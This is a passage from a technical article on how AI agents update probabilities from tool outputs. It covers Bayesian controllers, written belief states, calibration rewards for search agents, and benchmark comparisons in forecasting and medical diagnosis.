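| Program, Flash also sees the query and all earlier results | 0 | 63.1 |
| Program, Flash also sees the query and the agent's notes on the evidence | 0.35 | 64.9 |
| Program, as above but with short summaries of all results so far | 0.35 | 65.7 |
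| Model's own updates | none | 70.4 |

An exponent of 0 means the program did best by ignoring the evidence. An exponent of 0.35 shrinks a ratio of 1.9 to 1.25. Even the best version improved the Brier score over the starting probability by only about 40% as much as the model's own updates did.

The comparison favors the program in one way, because Murphy chose the exponents on the same 80 questions. In other ways it puts the program at a disadvantage. The agent had picked its searches to suit its own reasoning, and the likelihoods came from Flash, while the study's main forecasts came from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A "typical" rating from 0 to 10 also only roughly approximates a probability, although asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio worked even worse, with answers that were too extreme and often pointed in the wrong direction. With 80 questions, the size of the gap is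 also uncertain.

Small errors in each likelihood ratio also compound. If a model overstates every ratio by 20%, the combined ratio after ten returns is about six times too high. That may be one reason the best exponents were so low, along with overlap between search results.

A program that assigns each return a ratio once also can't go back and reconsider earlier returns, as the agent did in one forecast. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five attempts, the agent raised its probability to 0.65 when it learned of the executive order renaming the gulf, and kept it there through several more searches. Just before submitting, it combined two details it had already seen, which suggested that the site used old map images that someone would have to edit by hand. It cut its forecast to 0.28, and the answer turned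 out to be no. An ideal Bayesian would have updated as soon as the details appeared. The agent missed this connection in the other four attempts, so its ability to reconsider evidence this way is far from reliable.

### Keeping a written belief state

The model's own updates in that comparison already used the second design. At each step, the agent recorded a probability, its confidence, the key evidence for and against, and open questions. Murphy also ran the agent on 400 forecasts without this record.

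| Model | Brier Index without the record | Change with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

The record helped both Gemini models and probably either had no effect on GPT-5.4 or slightly hurt it. Nearly all of the gain came from questions from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, where the prompt included the current crowd forecast. On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the record and 84.2 with it. Repeating the crowd's forecast would have scored 81.5.

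It isn't clear why. When the Gemini models kept a record, the standard deviation of their repeated forecasts of the same market question fell from about 0.10 to 0.03, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly. So the record may stop some models from drifting as the context fills up. It might also lead to better searches, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

A record can also replace the history behind it. In a smaller test, one version of the agent kept everything it had read, and another kept only the latest record and the latest search results. On the 92 questions that both completed, the second version scored 2.4 points higher, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.4, so discarding the old search results did no obvious harm. For a coding agent that works for hours, being able to discard old results matters more than the small gain in accuracy.

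### One prompt in place of a program

BED-LLM, the question-choosing method described earlier, combines the two approaches. A program does the calculation, but a model supplies every likelihood. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it for 20 Questions with three newer models that can reason before answering, two from the Gemma 4 family and Qwen 3.6 35B. They compared it with a single prompt with instructions to list up to ten animals that were still possible, think of up to ten questions, work out the expected information gain of each, and ask the best one.

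The single prompt did about as well as BED-LLM throughout the game and better at some points. Filbry and colleagues conclude that such programs may be unnecessary for modern reasoning models. That seems right for 20 Questions, because the program had no information that the model lacked. It could only help by correcting the model's reasoning, and the newer models needed less correction.

The game also makes updating easier for the model, because the answers are mostly reliable and the whole history fits into one conversation. When an agent's work spans several conversations, its stated probabilities can contradict one another, as the betting tests showed. Filbry and colleagues would therefore still keep an explicit belief state, while letting the model do more of the updating itself.

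### Training the model to weigh evidence

A developer could also improve the model's own updating through *Bayesian teaching*, which means fine-tuning the model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule over a series of observations. Papamarkou and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues found this made models' updating more coherent. The training requires tasks where someone can calculate the correct posterior, so it is easiest where likelihoods are already known. A model that has learned to combine known likelihoods correctly may still misjudge how much evidence a web page provides.

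Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found that search made a model more confident in its wrong answers, took a different approach and rewarded models for stating their confidence accurately. They trained three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Let q be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The simplest reward gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

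- correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

A model that is right with probability p gets the highest average reward by reporting confidence q = p, so the reward encourages honesty. But that average is p², so a weak model gains little by improving. Raising its accuracy from 20% to 30% adds 0.05, half of what it would add without the penalty. An answer given with zero confidence also earns nothing, whether right or wrong. In the experiments, this reward lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

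Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers apart:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²]
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

Every correct answer now earns at least 1, and no wrong answer earns more than 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model still does best to report q = p. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best to claim 67%.

The table shows results on questions the models had not trained on. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence. The three figures in each cell are for the correctness-only reward, the simple Brier reward and the separated reward.

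| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8%, 21.2%, 36.6% | 0.61, 0.03, 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7%, 24.4%, 40.9% | 0.44, 0.05, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2%, 33.1%, 41.8% | 0.29, 0.04, 0.11 |

The separated reward removed around two thirds of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The models also got better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so they hadn't just lowered every confidence score. Results were weaker for hard mathematics with a Python tool. On AIME 2024 the calibration error fell only from 0.69 to 0.57, so the model's confidence was still nearly useless.

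This is good evidence that training can improve an agent's final confidence, at least in small models, but it doesn't show that the agent gives each tool output the right weight. Yang and colleagues came closer to that goal by training models to resist planted search errors, but the training had only small effects. A trained model is also harder to adjust than a separate controller. If correct patches become rarer, a developer can change the controller's prior from 0.30 to 0.03 in one line. A trained model's confidence may still reflect the mix of easy and hard questions it trained on, so the developer has to test whether telling it the new rate is enough.

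### Measured and guessed likelihoods

Explicit updating may do better than the alternatives when somebody has measured the likelihoods and worse when a model has to guess them, which would explain the results for both MoBayes and the forecasting agent. The table compares the program with the best rival in each test. The last row gives Brier Index scores, and the other rows show how often the system's first choice was right.

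| Test | Source of the program's likelihoods | Program | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, first simulator | Training records | 82% | 60% |
| DDXPlus, second simulator | Training records | 81% | 56% |
| AgentClinic, 100 patients | GPT-5.4 nano | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4's own patients | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1's own patients | Gemini 3.1 | 64% | 70% |
| Forecasts | Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7 | 70.4 |

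In the medical tests, the model guessed likelihoods for short, well-defined findings, such as how often a disease causes a fever. For the forecasts, it had to rate whole pages of search results, which is much harder, and the best exponents suggest that its ratings carried little usable information.

Two results don't fit. With guessed likelihoods, MoBayes still beat the large standalone models on the first 50 AgentClinic patients, scoring 76% against GPT-5.4's 60%. The disease list may have helped, and the researchers had taken some of the findings in the table from the benchmark's patient descriptions. BED-LLM also used guessed likelihoods and greatly improved older models. So a program can help even with guessed likelihoods if the model it replaces reasons badly enough.

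A more serious problem is that the tests with measured likelihoods changed two things at once. The program did the updating, and it also had a table of statistics from a million records that the systems it was compared with lacked. Nobody gave a strong reasoning model the same table and asked it to diagnose the same patients. In ProteinWorld, where the prompt contained the exact likelihoods, Gemma 4 31B matched a Bayesian program when it was allowed to reason. A strong model with access to the DDXPlus table would probably come close to MoBayes too.

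If so, most of the advantage on DDXPlus comes from the measurements, and any system that used them could have it. A program still has practical advantages. It gives the same answer every time, a developer can inspect each step, and the arithmetic takes almost no computing time. MoBayes chooses a question in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

### Dividing the work on a patch

A developer can use different designs for different tool outputs. The test suite gives a clear result and has a long record, so the controller can apply the suite's measured likelihood ratio. A pass raises the probability that the patch is correct from 0.30 to 0.66.

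Suppose other programmers have also discussed the patch at length. Their comments can't be looked up in a table directly, but the model can first sort the discussion into one of a few categories, such as "supportive", "mixed" and "worried", much as a model in MoBayes turns a patient's words into findings. The developer then checks how often the model chose each category for past patches that had passed the suite. If it chose "worried" for 10% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, the likelihood ratio is 1/3, and the probability that the patch is correct falls from 0.66 to 0.39. Counting only patches that passed the suite also accounts for any dependence between the two returns.

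Some tool outputs have no track record, such as the first search about an unfamiliar library. For these, it is probably better to let the model judge the claim directly and write down its reasons, because asking the model for likelihoods and multiplying them worked poorly in the forecasting study. The developer can test this choice by logging both the controller's probability and the model's for every patch, then comparing their Brier scores once the maintainers have finished their reviews.
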